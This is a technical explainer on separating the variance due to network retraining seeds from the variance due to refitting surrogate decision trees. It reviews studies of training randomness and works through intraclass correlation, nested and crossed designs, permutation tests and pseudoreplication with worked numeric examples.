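Earlier studies disagreed about which source of randomness in training matters most. Jordan cites two that found initial weights had more influence than data order, and one that found the opposite. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, compared the sources more systematically. They used a small network with two hidden layers on three tabular data sets (spoken letters, handwritten digits and artificial waveforms), and a ResNet on two image collections (CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST). For each data set and each of four batch sizes, they trained four pools of 100 networks: one varied only the initial weights, one only the data order, one only the dropout, and one all three.

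From each pool, Apicella and colleagues formed a Rashomon set, a group of nearly equally good models, by keeping the networks whose test accuracy came within a chosen tolerance of the best, from 0.1 to 3 points. They counted the networks in each set, which roughly indicates how many good solutions training can reach but not how far apart their weights are. They also measured ambiguity, the share of test inputs on which at least two networks in the set disagree.

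Their last measure compares explanations for two networks that predict the same class for an input, using the features that an attribution method ranks highest for each. Their main attribution method uses the gradient, the rate at which the network's output changes with each feature. Calculating the gradient for a trained network involves no random sampling, so differences in these attributions come from the networks themselves.

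On the tabular data, the initial weights mattered most. For spoken letters, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.6 to 1.8 points when only the initial weights varied, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for data order and 0.8 to 1.1 for dropout. When everything varied, it was 1.5 to 1.8, about the same as for initial weights alone. The test set has roughly 1,560 examples, so independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most about 0.9 points. Different initial weights therefore seem to have produced networks whose quality differed by more than the finite test set can explain. For handwritten digits, the same limit is about 0.6 points, and no observed value exceeded it, so those differences could be due to the finite test set.

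Varying the initial weights usually produced smaller Rashomon sets on the tabular data, because fewer networks came close to the best one. These smaller sets generally had higher ambiguity, and the features that were important varied more from network to network. Adding a network to a set can never lower its ambiguity, so smaller sets would tend to have less of it. Finding more ambiguity in them therefore makes the effect of the initial weights more convincing.

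On the image data, the choice of which random factor to vary mattered much less. This is roughly what we would expect if, as in the one-bit experiment, any small disturbance can send training to a different solution. But Apicella and colleagues point out that they used one type of network for tables and another for images, so they can't tell whether the data or the network type explains the difference. Ambiguity reached about 50 percent on CIFAR-10 and mostly stayed below 20 percent on Fashion-MNIST. These figures aren't comparable with the 16 percent disagreement on ImageNet, because an input counts as ambiguous if even one network among dozens gives a different prediction.

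Another limitation of the design is that the pools with fixed initial weights all started from the same draw of those weights. On the waveform data with the smallest batch size, those pools averaged 83.2 percent accuracy, compared with 84.5 percent when the initial weights varied, so the draw was probably slightly worse than average. The effects of data order and dropout might have been larger or smaller with another draw.

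### Opposite explanation maps from the same training setup

Retrained networks can also differ in their internal representations. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) studied this in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and carry a list of numbers for each patch through their layers. They also carry one list for the whole image, and the network's final step usually computes the answer from that list alone. A popular way to explain the network is to apply the final step to each patch's list instead, which produces a map that supposedly shows where in the image the network has found an object such as an elephant.

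People generally expect the patches that show the object to score higher than the background. Schaffer and colleagues call a network aligned if this is true for at least two-thirds of images, inverted if it is true for less than a third, and unexplainable if it is anywhere in between. They trained small transformers on artificial images, each with an object patch placed at random in a noisy background. They tested 147 configurations of task and data, training each with three seeds.

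The contrast between object and background had the greatest influence on which pattern emerged, but some configurations produced different patterns from different seeds. In at least one configuration, the three seeds gave an aligned network, an inverted one and an unexplainable one, even though networks trained on the same task performed about equally well. The method uses the network's own final step and fits no surrogate, so refit variance can't explain these differences.

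Three seeds are too few to estimate how often this happens in any one configuration. The networks also trained on newly generated images at every step, so a new seed changed the training examples as well as the random choices in training. These runs therefore differ slightly from retraining on a fixed data set, although every run within a configuration drew its images from the same distribution.

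Schaffer and colleagues also prove that the maps can differ even when the outputs are identical. They construct a one-layer transformer that classifies a simple kind of artificial image as well as is mathematically possible. One number in its weights, α, can change without affecting the output for any image. When α is positive, the maps are aligned on average, and when it is −1 or less, they are inverted. As α becomes very large in either direction, the contrast between object and background fades. Two such networks would give the same output for every query, so an analyst who used the same query sample and fitting seed would get exactly the same tree from both, even if their patch maps were opposites.

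## Splitting the total variation into two parts

Suppose an analyst picks one network at random from all those that retraining could produce, fits one tree to it, and records some numerical property Y of the tree. Y might have been different with another network, and also with another refit to the same network. A standard identity, the law of total variance, divides the variance of Y between these two sources:

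Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | network]) + E[Var(Y | network)]

E[Y | network] is μ, a network's average over refits, so the first term is the variance of μ across networks, or the *network variance*. The second term is the refit variance, averaged over networks. The identity holds for any property with a finite variance, even if the trees are much less stable for some networks than for others.

It also holds for properties that are either 1 or 0, such as whether a tree splits first on a given feature. The variance of such a property is p(1 − p), where p is the share of trees that have it, so it can't exceed 0.25, and unstable fitting can account for most of that. With 1,000 queries per tree, at least 27 of the 100 mammogram trees split first on the mass's margin instead of its shape. The refit variance of "splits first on shape" was therefore at least 0.27 × 0.73, or about 0.20. If trees fitted to other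 forests were as unstable, the variance between forests would be at most 0.05, a fifth of the total.

Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, applied the same identity to network predictions to separate the variance due to the draw of training data from the variance due to the training seed. For each network width they trained 100 networks, with ten seeds for the outer source of randomness and ten for the inner one. On two image collections, once the networks had more than enough parameters to fit the data, the variance due to the training seed shrank as width increased, while the variance due to the data levelled off. The total variance also fell, and the split was needed to show which source was responsible.

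The average of ten trainings on one data set only estimates the average over all possible trainings, and the same is true of ten refits to one network. The errors in these estimates add to their spread, so their variance overstates the first term of the identity, but this can be corrected with a little algebra.

### A model for repeated refits

Write yᵢⱼ for the property of the j-th tree fitted to the i-th network. Then

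yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average over all networks and refits, aᵢ is the amount by which network i's average differs from μ, and eᵢⱼ is the amount by which refit j to network i differs from that network's average. The network variance, σₐ², is the variance of the aᵢ, and the refit variance, σₑ², is the variance of the eᵢⱼ. Statisticians call the model nested because each refit belongs to a single network. The second refit to one network has nothing in common with the second refit to another, as long as every tree gets its own query sample.

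With one tree per network, the analyst sees only the sum aᵢ + eᵢ₁, whose variance is σₐ² + σₑ². Adding more networks would estimate this total more precisely but would not show how it divides between σₐ² and σₑ².

Suppose instead that the analyst trains m networks and fits r trees to each. Let ȳᵢ be the average for network i and ȳ the average of all the trees. The refit variance comes from the differences between trees fitted to the same network:

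MSW = Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ)² / (m(r − 1))

This is the mean square within networks (MSW). The term aᵢ is the same for every tree fitted to network i, so it cancels out of each difference, and MSW estimates σₑ² alone. The divisor is m(r − 1) instead of mr because ȳᵢ is computed from the same r trees, so it lies closer to them than the true average does.

Next come the differences between networks. Each network's average is μ + aᵢ plus the average of r refit errors, so its variance is σₐ² + σₑ²/r. The second part is the excess that the correction has to remove. It is convenient to multiply everything by r, which gives the mean square between networks:

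MSB = r Σᵢ (ȳᵢ − ȳ)² / (m − 1)

MSB estimates rσₐ² + σₑ². Subtracting MSW removes the refit variance, and dividing by r leaves an estimate of the network variance:

σₐ² ≈ (MSB − MSW) / r

The *intraclass correlation* is the network variance as a share of the total. Substituting the estimates gives

σₐ² / (σₐ² + σₑ²) ≈ (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (r − 1)MSW)

This is an old calculation with a large literature in medicine, where researchers use it to check whether an instrument can tell patients apart. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, derive it for repeated measurements on a group of people. Here, networks take the place of patients, and each fitted tree provides a reading. The intraclass correlation is also the correlation between two readings of the same network, so a value near 1 means that a single tree is a good guide to what other refits would show.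 A value near 0 means that two trees fitted to the same network differ almost as much as two trees fitted to different networks.

The ratio F = MSB/MSW is a quick check on whether there is any network variance. If there is none, both mean squares estimate σₑ² and F should be close to 1. Dividing the last formula through by MSW expresses the intraclass correlation in terms of F:

(F − 1) / (F + r − 1)

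An analyst can therefore calculate the intraclass correlation from a published F ratio without seeing the data, as long as all groups are the same size and that size is known.

### Nine trees worked by hand

Take as the property the percentage of inputs whose path through the tree tests a particular feature, say the patient's age. An analyst trains three networks and fits three trees to each, with these invented results:

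| | First tree | Second tree | Third tree | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 40 | 44 | 48 | 44 |
| Network 2 | 50 | 54 | 58 | 54 |
| Network 3 | 41 | 45 | 49 | 45 |

Within each network, the trees differ from their average by −4, 0 and 4. The squares of these differences sum to 32 per network and 96 in all. Dividing 96 by m(r − 1) = 6 gives MSW = 16.

The overall average is 47.67, and the three networks' averages differ from it by −3.67, 6.33 and −2.67. The squares of these differences add up to 60.67. Multiplying by r = 3 gives 182, and dividing by m − 1 = 2 gives MSB = 91.

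The estimated refit variance is therefore 16, and the estimated network variance is (91 − 16)/3 = 25. The intraclass correlation is 25/41, or 0.61, so differences between networks account for an estimated 61% of the variance in how often the trees test age.

If the analyst had fitted only one tree to each network, they could have got any of the three results in each row, which makes 27 possible data sets. The variance across networks would have been 1 if the results were 48, 50 and 49, and 102 if they were 40, 58 and 41. The variance averaged over all 27 data sets is exactly 41, the sum of the two estimated variances. With only one of these data sets, the analyst could not have separated the variance due to tree fitting from the variance due to the network's seed.

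With nine trees, F is 91/16, or 5.69. If the aᵢ and eᵢⱼ follow normal distributions and there is no network variance, an F of at least 5.69 would occur about 4 percent of the time. This is moderate evidence that the networks differ, but nine trees give little information about how much.

*Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* (Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of putting a confidence interval around the estimate. Searle's method is exact if the normal model holds. In that case, F is a draw from the standard F distribution multiplied by 1 + rσₐ²/σₑ². For three networks with three trees each, the middle 95 percent of the standard distribution lies between 0.0254 and 7.26. Dividing 5.69 by these numbers gives limits of 224 and 0.78 for the multiplier. Substituting these limits for F in (F − 1)/(F + 2) gives an interval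 from −0.08 to 0.99 for the intraclass correlation.

This interval includes zero even though the p-value is below 0.05, because the interval leaves 2.5 percent in each tail while the F test puts all 5 percent in the upper tail. A 90 percent interval would start just above zero, at 0.03.

With so few networks, the choice of estimator also noticeably affects the result. Mondal and colleagues note that the standard estimate tends to be too low and that a maximum-likelihood alternative, which multiplies MSB by (m − 1)/m, is also biased. For these nine trees, the alternative gives 0.48 instead of 0.61. With fifty networks, the two estimates would be nearly equal.

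The interval is wide mostly because there are only three networks. Even if the analyst knew the three averages perfectly, a 95 percent interval for the network variance would run from about a quarter of the estimate to about forty times it.

### When the estimated variance is negative

The estimated network variance can be negative, even though a true variance can't be. Suppose the trees for the second network had scored 42, 46 and 50. The network averages would then be 44, 46 and 45, MSB would be 3, and MSW would still be 16. The estimated network variance would be (3 − 16)/3, or about −4.3, and the intraclass correlation would be about −0.37.

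This happens because the estimate is a difference between two noisy numbers. The three averages happened to be closer together than refit noise alone would usually make them, so subtracting the expected noise took away too much. Liljequist and colleagues call a negative intraclass correlation simply a bad estimate, and say it is more likely when there are few subjects.

A negative estimate of the network variance is quite likely with three networks and three refits each. If the true network variance were zero and the normal model held, 58 percent of such experiments would give one. About 16 percent would even if the true network variance were 25 and the true refit variance 16, the values estimated from the nine trees. A negative estimate from a small experiment is therefore compatible with a network variance larger than the refit variance, and it does not prove that retraining has no effect.

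Replacing a negative estimate with zero is harmless for a single estimate, as long as the analyst says so, but it biases an average over many estimates upward. Suppose an analyst estimates the network variance for each of 30 features, and retraining affects none of them. The negative estimates should cancel the positive ones. If the analyst sets the negative ones to zero, only the positive errors remain, so the average is positive even though the true network variance is zero.

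A negative estimate can also mean that the statistical model is wrong. *On Jones et al.'s method for extending Bland-Altman plots*, which covers several observers measuring the same subjects, gives two possible causes: sampling variation, and a negative correlation between measurements that the model treats as independent. Dividing one fixed pool of queries among the tree refits to each network could create such a correlation. If one refit receives more than its share of elderly patients, the others receive fewer, so their errors tend to offset one another and the network averages come out too close together. Reusing the same r query samples for every network also lowers the estimate, because the samples' shared effects increase MSW but not MSB. A strongly negative estimate from a large experiment is a reason to check how the queries were drawn.

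### Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds in BERT

D'Amour and colleagues used a nested design of this kind in their study of the language model BERT, although they fitted no surrogates. They pretrained the model five times on the same text, changing only the seed. For each of several tasks, they then fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times, again changing only the seed, which gave 100 networks per task in five groups of 20.

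The networks' tasks included scoring how similar two sentences are in meaning, working out which noun a pronoun refers to, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To see whether the networks relied on gender stereotypes in the similarity task, D'Amour and colleagues compared, for example, how similar "a doctor is walking" scored to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". They repeated this for many professions and correlated the differences in score with the actual percentage of women in each profession. Across the 100 networks, this correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all the networks were about equally good at the similarity task.

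For each measure, D'Amour and colleagues report an F ratio that compares the variation between pretraining seeds with the variation within them. Their table captions mistakenly give the ratio as within over between. The main text correctly gives it as between over within, and the p-values are consistent with an ordinary F ratio for five groups of 20. With r = 20, the intraclass correlation is (F − 1)/(F + 19). The last column of the table applies this formula to their published ratios, but they do not report the resulting values themselves.

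| Measure | F | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity, accuracy | 5.66 | 0.19 |
| Sentence similarity, correlation with gender | 9.66 | 0.30 |
| Pronouns, accuracy | 48.98 | 0.71 |
| Pronouns, correlation with gender | 7.91 | 0.26 |
| Inference, accuracy on familiar genres | 1.71 | 0.03 |
| Inference, accuracy on other genres | 20.18 | 0.49 |

The pretraining seed explains almost none of the variance in accuracy on the inference task for the familiar genres, and about half for the other genres. D'Amour and colleagues also tested inference on 12 sets of deliberately tricky examples, such as ones with spelling errors or irrelevant phrases. The same conversion gives values between 0.16 and 0.55 for these sets.

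These values are shares of the variance, so a large share can still be a small amount. The highest value in the table, 0.71, is for accuracy on pronouns, which only ranged from 0.960 to 0.965. The correlation with gender on sentence similarity varied far more, but pretraining accounts for 30 percent of its variance. An analyst who reports an intraclass correlation for trees should therefore also report the two variances.

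D'Amour and colleagues say that the assumptions of a valid F test probably don't hold and that they give the p-values only for a sense of scale. The intraclass correlations need the same caution. Even if the assumptions held, estimates from five pretraining seeds would be very uncertain. Searle's method would give a 95 percent interval of about 0.10 to 0.80 for the correlation of 0.30, and about 0.44 to 0.95 for the correlation of 0.71.

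Both levels of this design vary training seeds. The variation within a group comes from fine-tuning the network again, not from refitting a surrogate, so these numbers don't measure how stable a tree fitted to BERT would be. The arithmetic would be the same in an experiment with trees, but the inner seed would have to be the one used to fit the tree.

### Measuring the distance between whole trees

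Everything so far requires the analyst to reduce each tree to one number. Any single number leaves out most of the tree, and choosing it after looking at the trees risks the problem that Bastani and colleagues had with "chlorides". The analyst can instead choose a distance between trees and compare them in pairs.

A functional distance compares the trees' outputs, for instance by the share of test inputs that they put in different classes. A structural distance compares how the trees are built, for instance by the share of positions in the top three layers where they test different features. Two trees that split on age and shape in opposite orders can have a functional distance of zero but a considerable structural distance. Analysts need a functional distance to find out whether the networks behave differently, and a structural one if they plan to interpret the splits.

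Trees cannot be averaged, so the mean squares have to be computed from differences between pairs of trees instead of differences from an average. In the example with nine trees, the squared difference between two trees fitted to the same network is 32 on average, which is twice the refit variance of 16. The squared difference between trees fitted to different networks is 82 on average, twice the total variance of 41. Subtracting gives 50, twice the network variance, so the network share of the total variance is again 50/82, or 0.61.

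Suppose an analyst fits several trees to each of two networks and measures the distances between them. The average distance is 0.20 between trees fitted to the first network, 0.24 between trees fitted to the second, and 0.30 between a tree from the first and a tree from the second. Two trees fitted to the same network therefore differ by 0.22 on average, so only 0.08 of the 0.30, a little over a quarter, exceeds the refit baseline. Someone who had fitted only one tree to each network would expect a distance of about 0.30 and might attribute all of it to the networks.

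The *energy distance* turns this comparison into a formal measure. Let X and X′ be two independent refits to the first network, let Y and Y′ be two independent refits to the second, and let d be the distance between trees. The energy distance is

2E[d(X, Y)] − E[d(X, X′)] − E[d(Y, Y′)]

With the averages above it is 0.60 − 0.20 − 0.24 = 0.16, twice the excess over the baseline.

*DISCO analysis* (Rizzo and Székely, 2010) builds an analysis of variance on this quantity. It assumes that each observation is a list of numbers and uses the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between lists, raised to a power between 0 and 2. For any power below 2, the energy distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. At a power of 2, it is zero whenever the averages are equal, and if each tree is described by a single number, the method becomes ordinary analysis of variance.

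The power matters if two networks differ in how stable their trees are. Suppose every tree fitted to one network has its first split at a threshold of 50, while trees fitted to another split at 45 or 55 with equal probability. Both average 50, so squared distances give an energy distance of zero. Plain distances give 2 × 5 − 0 − 5 = 5. The networks do differ, perhaps because the second has two nearly tied thresholds while the first has one clear best threshold, but this difference is not part of the network variance, which depends only on averages.

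If we write a tree's classes on a set of test inputs as a list of zeros and ones, the number of inputs on which two trees disagree equals the squared Euclidean distance between their lists. Using the disagreement rate unchanged therefore means using a power of 2. The result shows whether the same share of refits assigns each input to class 1, but it can miss other differences. Taking the square root of each disagreement rate reduces the power to 1.

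### Analysis of variance on distances

Rizzo and Székely divide the total dispersion of all the observations into a part between groups and a part within them, and they form a ratio in the style of F. When every network has the same number of trees r, their ratio reduces to a simple formula. Let b be the average distance between trees fitted to different networks and w the average distance between trees fitted to the same network. Then

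F = 1 + r(b − w) / w

For the two networks above, with five trees each, F is 1 + 5 × 0.08/0.22, or about 2.8. The squared differences in the nine-tree example give F = 1 + 3 × 50/32 = 5.69, the same value as before.

Anderson (2001) earlier developed a similar method for ecologists, who need to compare whole communities of species. Ecologists often use measures of dissimilarity for which no average community exists, just as there is no average tree. Her method uses the geometric fact that the sum of squared distances from a set of points to their centre equals the sum of squared distances between all pairs of points, divided by the number of points. For the trees that scored 40, 44 and 48, the squared differences between pairs are 16, 16 and 64, which add up to 96. Dividing by 3 gives 32, the same sum of squares that came from the average of 44. The analyst can therefore calculate the sums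 of squares from a table of distances without locating the centre.

Anderson's method accepts any measure of dissimilarity, including structural distances between trees that don't correspond to Euclidean distances. Rizzo and Székely's guarantees don't apply to such measures, and the energy distance could be negative. Anderson squares the distances before adding them up, whereas Rizzo and Székely's most natural choice is to leave them unsquared, so the two methods can give different F ratios for the same table. With Anderson's method, an analyst should enter the square root of a disagreement rate, so that squaring it recovers the rate. Entering the rate itself would amount to raising a Euclidean distance to the fourth power, which is outside the range that Rizzo and Székely's theorem covers.

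Anderson intended her test to find differences in location, where groups of points have different centres, but she warns that it also responds to differences in spread. A large F could therefore arise because one network's trees vary much more from refit to refit than another's. Comparing the average distances within each network helps to distinguish the two cases. In the example they are 0.20 and 0.24, so any difference in spread is slight.

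### Shuffling the trees

The standard F tables don't apply to these ratios, and an ordinary significance test doesn't work on the distances because they aren't independent. Five trees from each of two networks give 45 pairwise distances, and one unusual tree affects nine of them. Both methods instead use a permutation test like the earlier one for image classifiers, except that they shuffle trees.

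If the two networks are the same as far as the surrogate method can detect, it makes no difference which tree came from which network. The analyst can therefore reassign the trees at random, keeping the group sizes the same, and recalculate F. The p-value is the share of all possible assignments, including the real one, for which F is at least as large as the observed value. The test doesn't assume normality, but it does require the trees to be *exchangeable* under the null hypothesis, meaning that any reordering of them would have been equally likely. Independent refits with the same settings satisfy this. Trees fitted with 1,000 queries for one network and 10,000 for the other would not be exchangeable, even if the networks were identical.

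There are only 280 ways to divide the nine trees into three groups of three, so we can check them all. Eleven of them give an F of at least 5.69. The p-value is therefore 11/280, or 0.039, close to the 0.041 from the normal model.

In a small experiment, the number of possible assignments limits how small the p-value can be. Anderson gives the number of distinct outcomes for m groups of r observations as

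(mr)! / (m! (r!)ᵐ)

For two networks with three refits each, the formula gives 720/(2 × 36) = 10 outcomes. Even if the refits to each network were identical and every tree from the first network were completely different from every tree from the second, the p-value would be 1/10. The smallest possible p-value falls to 0.029 with four refits per network (35 outcomes) and to 0.008 with five (126 outcomes).

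Larger experiments have too many assignments to check, so the analyst draws a random sample of them. For R random shuffles, Rizzo and Székely calculate the p-value as (1 + k)/(R + 1), where k is the number of shuffles with an F at least as large as the observed one. Anderson recommends at least 1,000 shuffles for tests at the 0.05 level and 5,000 at the 0.01 level. More shuffles make the estimated p-value more precise, but they don't remove the lower limit on it that comes from having few trees. With two networks and three refits each, about a tenth of the shuffles would reproduce the original grouping.

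With three networks, the overall test on nine trees could in principle reach a p-value of 1/280, which would be strong evidence that the networks are not all alike. But a follow-up test on any two of them would use only six trees and couldn't reach a p-value below 0.1, so the analyst couldn't use this test to show which networks differ.

What to shuffle also depends on the question. One of Anderson's examples is an experiment on how marine life colonises wooden panels of different sizes, with two panels of the same size attached to each stick. To test whether the sticks differed, she shuffled individual panels among sticks with the same panel size and time in the water. To test the effect of panel size, she shuffled whole sticks, keeping each pair of panels together, because panels on the same stick share any effects of that stick.

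Trees fitted to the same network share its peculiarities. Suppose an analyst trains three networks with each of two methods and compares the methods with a permutation test. If the analyst shuffled individual trees, every refit would count as new evidence about the training method, and a few unusual networks could produce a very small p-value. The analyst has to move all the trees fitted to a network together. Six networks can be split into two groups of three in only ten distinct ways, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1, however many trees the analyst fits to each network.

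## Designing an experiment that separates the two

The claim an experiment on surrogates tests determines what the analyst has to repeat. The claim may be that two particular networks differ, such as the one a hospital uses now and its proposed replacement. It may be that a training procedure yields varied networks, so that it matters which seed the hospital used. Or it may be that a change to the procedure, such as a new way of augmenting the data, alters the mechanism of the resulting networks. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for engineers, advises deciding what counts as one independent observation before fixing the rest of the design, since careful statistics can't rescue a poorly designed experiment.

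### What counts as one independent case

Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, imagines a study of how fast maple leaves rot at two depths in a lake. The experimenter leaves eight bags of leaves at one spot a metre deep and eight more at one spot ten metres deep. A significance test on the bags can show that the two spots differ, but not that depth matters, because two spots at the same depth might differ just as much. Hurlbert calls this error *pseudoreplication*, which means testing for an effect against a measure of random variation that doesn't match the hypothesis. The independent cases in this study are the spots, which the bags only measure.

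Refitting a surrogate to a network repeats a measurement of that network. If the claim is about two particular networks, 20 refits to each count as 20 measurements of each. The same refits can't support a claim that changing the training procedure alters the mechanism, because training has been run only once per condition. For that claim, each retrained network counts as one independent case, so three networks per condition with 20 refits each give three cases per condition, not 60.

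Treating refits of the same network as independent produces many false positives. Suppose the changed procedure has no effect, and the refit variance is 16 and the network variance 25, as estimated from the nine trees in the earlier example. A t-test at the 5 percent level that counts 60 independent trees per condition would give a significant result about 62 percent of the time. With 200 refits per network instead of 20, it would do so about 88 percent of the time. Trees fitted to the same network share its peculiarities, so differences between networks can look like an effect of the procedure.

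Hurlbert gives a similar calculation for a herbicide that has no effect on beetles. One half of a field has 52 beetles per square metre and the other has 50, and the experimenter sprays only one half. With three samples from each half, the chance of a false positive is 6 percent. With 30 samples it is 16 percent, and it approaches 100 percent with more samples. If the experimenter instead sprays randomly chosen small plots, the chance stays at 5 percent regardless of the number of plots.

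The remedy is to average the refits to each network and analyse one number per network. Hurlbert recommends the same for samples from a field plot, and says that more elaborate nested analyses are no better at detecting a treatment effect. With three networks per condition and the variances above, the two conditions would typically have to differ by about 11.5 points to reach significance. With ten networks per condition and eight refits to each, about 5 points would be enough. Krishnamachari suggests ten seeds as a practical minimum and calls 30 comfortable.

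Finding no difference between the networks within a condition in a preliminary test does not justify pooling all their trees. Hurlbert found ecologists pooling data from field plots this way and rejects the practice because we already know that two plots are never identical. The test can also miss differences large enough to matter. If the network variance were only 2 and the refit variance 16, a test on three networks per condition with 20 refits each would miss the difference between networks about 40 percent of the time. Over all such experiments, counting every tree as a separate case would produce false positives about 27 percent of the time.

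The false-positive rates above follow from the two variances, whatever we call the error, and would fall to 5 percent only if the network variance were zero. Schank, in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?*, argues that the worry about pseudoreplication comes from misunderstandings of hypothesis testing and statistical independence, but this argument doesn't change those rates. In a reply to critics twenty years after his original paper, Hurlbert did allow that some experiments without replicated treatments have valid tests.

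Replication is sometimes too expensive, for instance when each network is a large language model. Hurlbert accepts unreplicated experiments in such cases, but he objects to significance tests that make their conclusions look firmer than they are. Without replicates, the analyst can still test whether these two networks differ and describe the spread of the refits. Hurlbert prefers to report spread as a standard deviation, because readers are more likely to treat a standard error as a test of the treatment.

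### Using the same training seed in both conditions

An analyst still needs replication when the old and new procedures share a training seed, because a seed that suits one may not suit the other. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) explains that one method may do better than another just because that seed happened to give it good initial weights or a good order of training examples.

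*The Order Is The Message* (2026), a study of the order of training examples, reports detailed measurements from only one seed, chosen because it was about average in preliminary runs. In further runs with six seeds, networks trained with a fixed random order learned to generalise from every seed, but networks trained with a different ordering failed to do so from one. An experiment that used only the seed where generalisation failed would have suggested a much larger difference between the orderings than an experiment that used any one of the others.

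Pairing helps when the two conditions share something substantial. If the changed procedure is a different way of fine-tuning, the analyst can fine-tune each pretrained network both ways and analyse the difference within each pair. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) made many interventions on each network, but reduced the results to one per seed and used paired differences where methods shared a pretrained model.

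### Fresh or shared query samples

So far, every refit has had its own query sample. The analyst could instead draw r samples once and use each of them for every network. Statisticians call the resulting design *crossed*, because every network meets every sample. The model gains a term for the sample:

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here bⱼ is the amount by which sample j raises or lowers the property for every network. For example, a sample with many elderly patients may lead any tree to split on age more often. The remainder, eᵢⱼ, is specific to the pairing of network i with sample j.

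When the analyst subtracts one network's result from another's on the same sample, bⱼ cancels. Suppose the refit variance of 16 consists of 12 from the sample and 4 from the remainder. The noise in the difference between two trees then has a variance of 16 + 16 = 32 with fresh samples, but only 4 + 4 = 8 with a shared sample. Matching the shared sample's precision with fresh samples would take four times as many refits. *Nested designs* (Krzywinski, Altman and Blainey, 2014) describes the same technique for laboratory animals. If the same mouse can be used for several drugs, differences between mice no longer obscure differences between drugs.

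Here are invented results for two networks and five shared samples, where the property is again the percentage of inputs whose path through the tree tests the patient's age:

| Query sample | Network 1 | Network 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39 | 51 | 12 |
| B | 47 | 58 | 11 |
| C | 44 | 50 | 6 |
| D | 49 | 57 | 8 |
| E | 41 | 54 | 13 |
| Average | 44 | 54 | 10 |

The differences have a variance of 8.5, so their average has a standard error of √(8.5/5), or 1.30. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the networks runs from 6.4 to 13.6. If the same ten numbers had come from ten separate samples, the interval would run from 4.4 to 15.6.

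With only one shared sample, the analyst would have a single difference, such as 6 from sample C or 13 from sample E, and no way to estimate how much it would vary with another sample. As the first section explained, if trees fitted with one shared sample and fitting seed differ, that proves only that the networks gave different outputs somewhere. Two shared samples are enough to compute an interval, but it would extend 12.7 standard errors either side of the average, compared with 2.8 for five samples.

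The analysis has to match the design. The nested formula underestimates the network variance when networks share samples, as the previous section noted. With the variances above, it would give 25 − 12/r on average, or 21 with three shared samples. The analyst should replace MSW with the mean square of what remains after removing both the network averages and the sample averages:

MSR = Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ − ȳⱼ + ȳ)² / ((m − 1)(r − 1))

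where ȳⱼ is the average over networks for sample j. The network variance is then (MSB − MSR)/r. For the table above, MSR is 4.25.

Sharing inputs is straightforward when the analyst draws them all in advance. It is less complete for procedures such as Trepan and *Approximation trees*, which draw more inputs as the tree grows. Once two trees split differently, their new inputs come from different regions, and some of the sample's effect no longer cancels.

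### The interaction has no automatic owner

If each query sample has its own fixed fitting seed, fitting a tree to the same network with the same sample always gives the same result. The term eᵢⱼ is then the *interaction* between network and sample, with no leftover randomness. For example, one network may give unusual predictions for elderly patients, so a sample with many elderly patients changes that network's tree more than the other networks' trees.

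The interaction doesn't clearly belong to either the networks or the fitting. Under the law of total variance, where it is counted depends on which source the analyst holds fixed first. If we average over samples for each network, the network variance is 25 and the refit variance is 12 + 4 = 16, so the networks' share is 61 percent, as before. If we start with the samples instead, they account for 12, and the variance between networks that share a sample is 25 + 4 = 29. The networks' share is then 71 percent, for the same networks and trees.

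The same ambiguity affected research on why neural networks make errors. Neal and colleagues separated the variance due to the training data from the variance due to the training seed, but noted that this was one of several possible splits. The choice of split matters for double descent, in which test error can rise as a network grows, peak around the size at which the network can just fit the training data exactly, and then fall again.

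Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, calculated the variance exactly for a simplified network whose first layer keeps its random initial weights. If they held the training data fixed first, as Neal and colleagues had done, the peak appeared to come from the initial weights. If they held the initial weights fixed first, it appeared to come from the data. They then split the variance into three parts,

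V = V_P + V_D + V_PD

where V_P is the variance that the initial weights explain alone, V_D is the variance that the data explain alone, and V_PD is what the two explain together beyond that. Only V_PD grew without limit at the peak. This has a practical consequence, because averaging over either the initial weights or the data is enough to remove the peak.

An analyst with a crossed design can report all three parts in the same way, as 25, 12 and 4. When a single number is needed, the interaction counts as refit variance under this report's definitions, because a network's μ is an average over query samples. The interaction is another reason not to rely on one shared sample. If the analyst used the same sample for a hundred networks, the variance across their trees would be about 29, and the analyst could not tell from the data that 4 of it depended on the choice of sample.

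### How many refits for each network

Training a network usually costs much more than fitting a tree. Suppose that a network costs C and a refit costs c, and that the analyst wants the average of some property over all the networks that a procedure can produce. With m networks and r fresh refits to each, the estimated average has variance

V = (σₐ² + σₑ²/r) / m

and the experiment costs B = m(C + rc). Substituting m = B/(C + rc) gives

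V = (σₐ² + σₑ²/r)(C + rc) / B

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. Two of them, σₐ²C and σₑ²c, don't depend on r. The other two are rcσₐ², which grows with r, and Cσₑ²/r, which shrinks. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal:

r = √((C/c) × (σₑ²/σₐ²))

If training a network takes 100 times as much compute as a refit, the surrogate-fitting variance is 16, and the seed-to-seed variance is 25, then the best number of refits per network, r, is √(100 × 16/25) = 8. The budget doesn't appear in the formula, so an analyst with a larger budget should train more networks and keep r the same. Choosing r is an old problem in agricultural and survey statistics. Headrick and Zumbo (2005) trace one solution for a fixed budget to Brooks in 1955.

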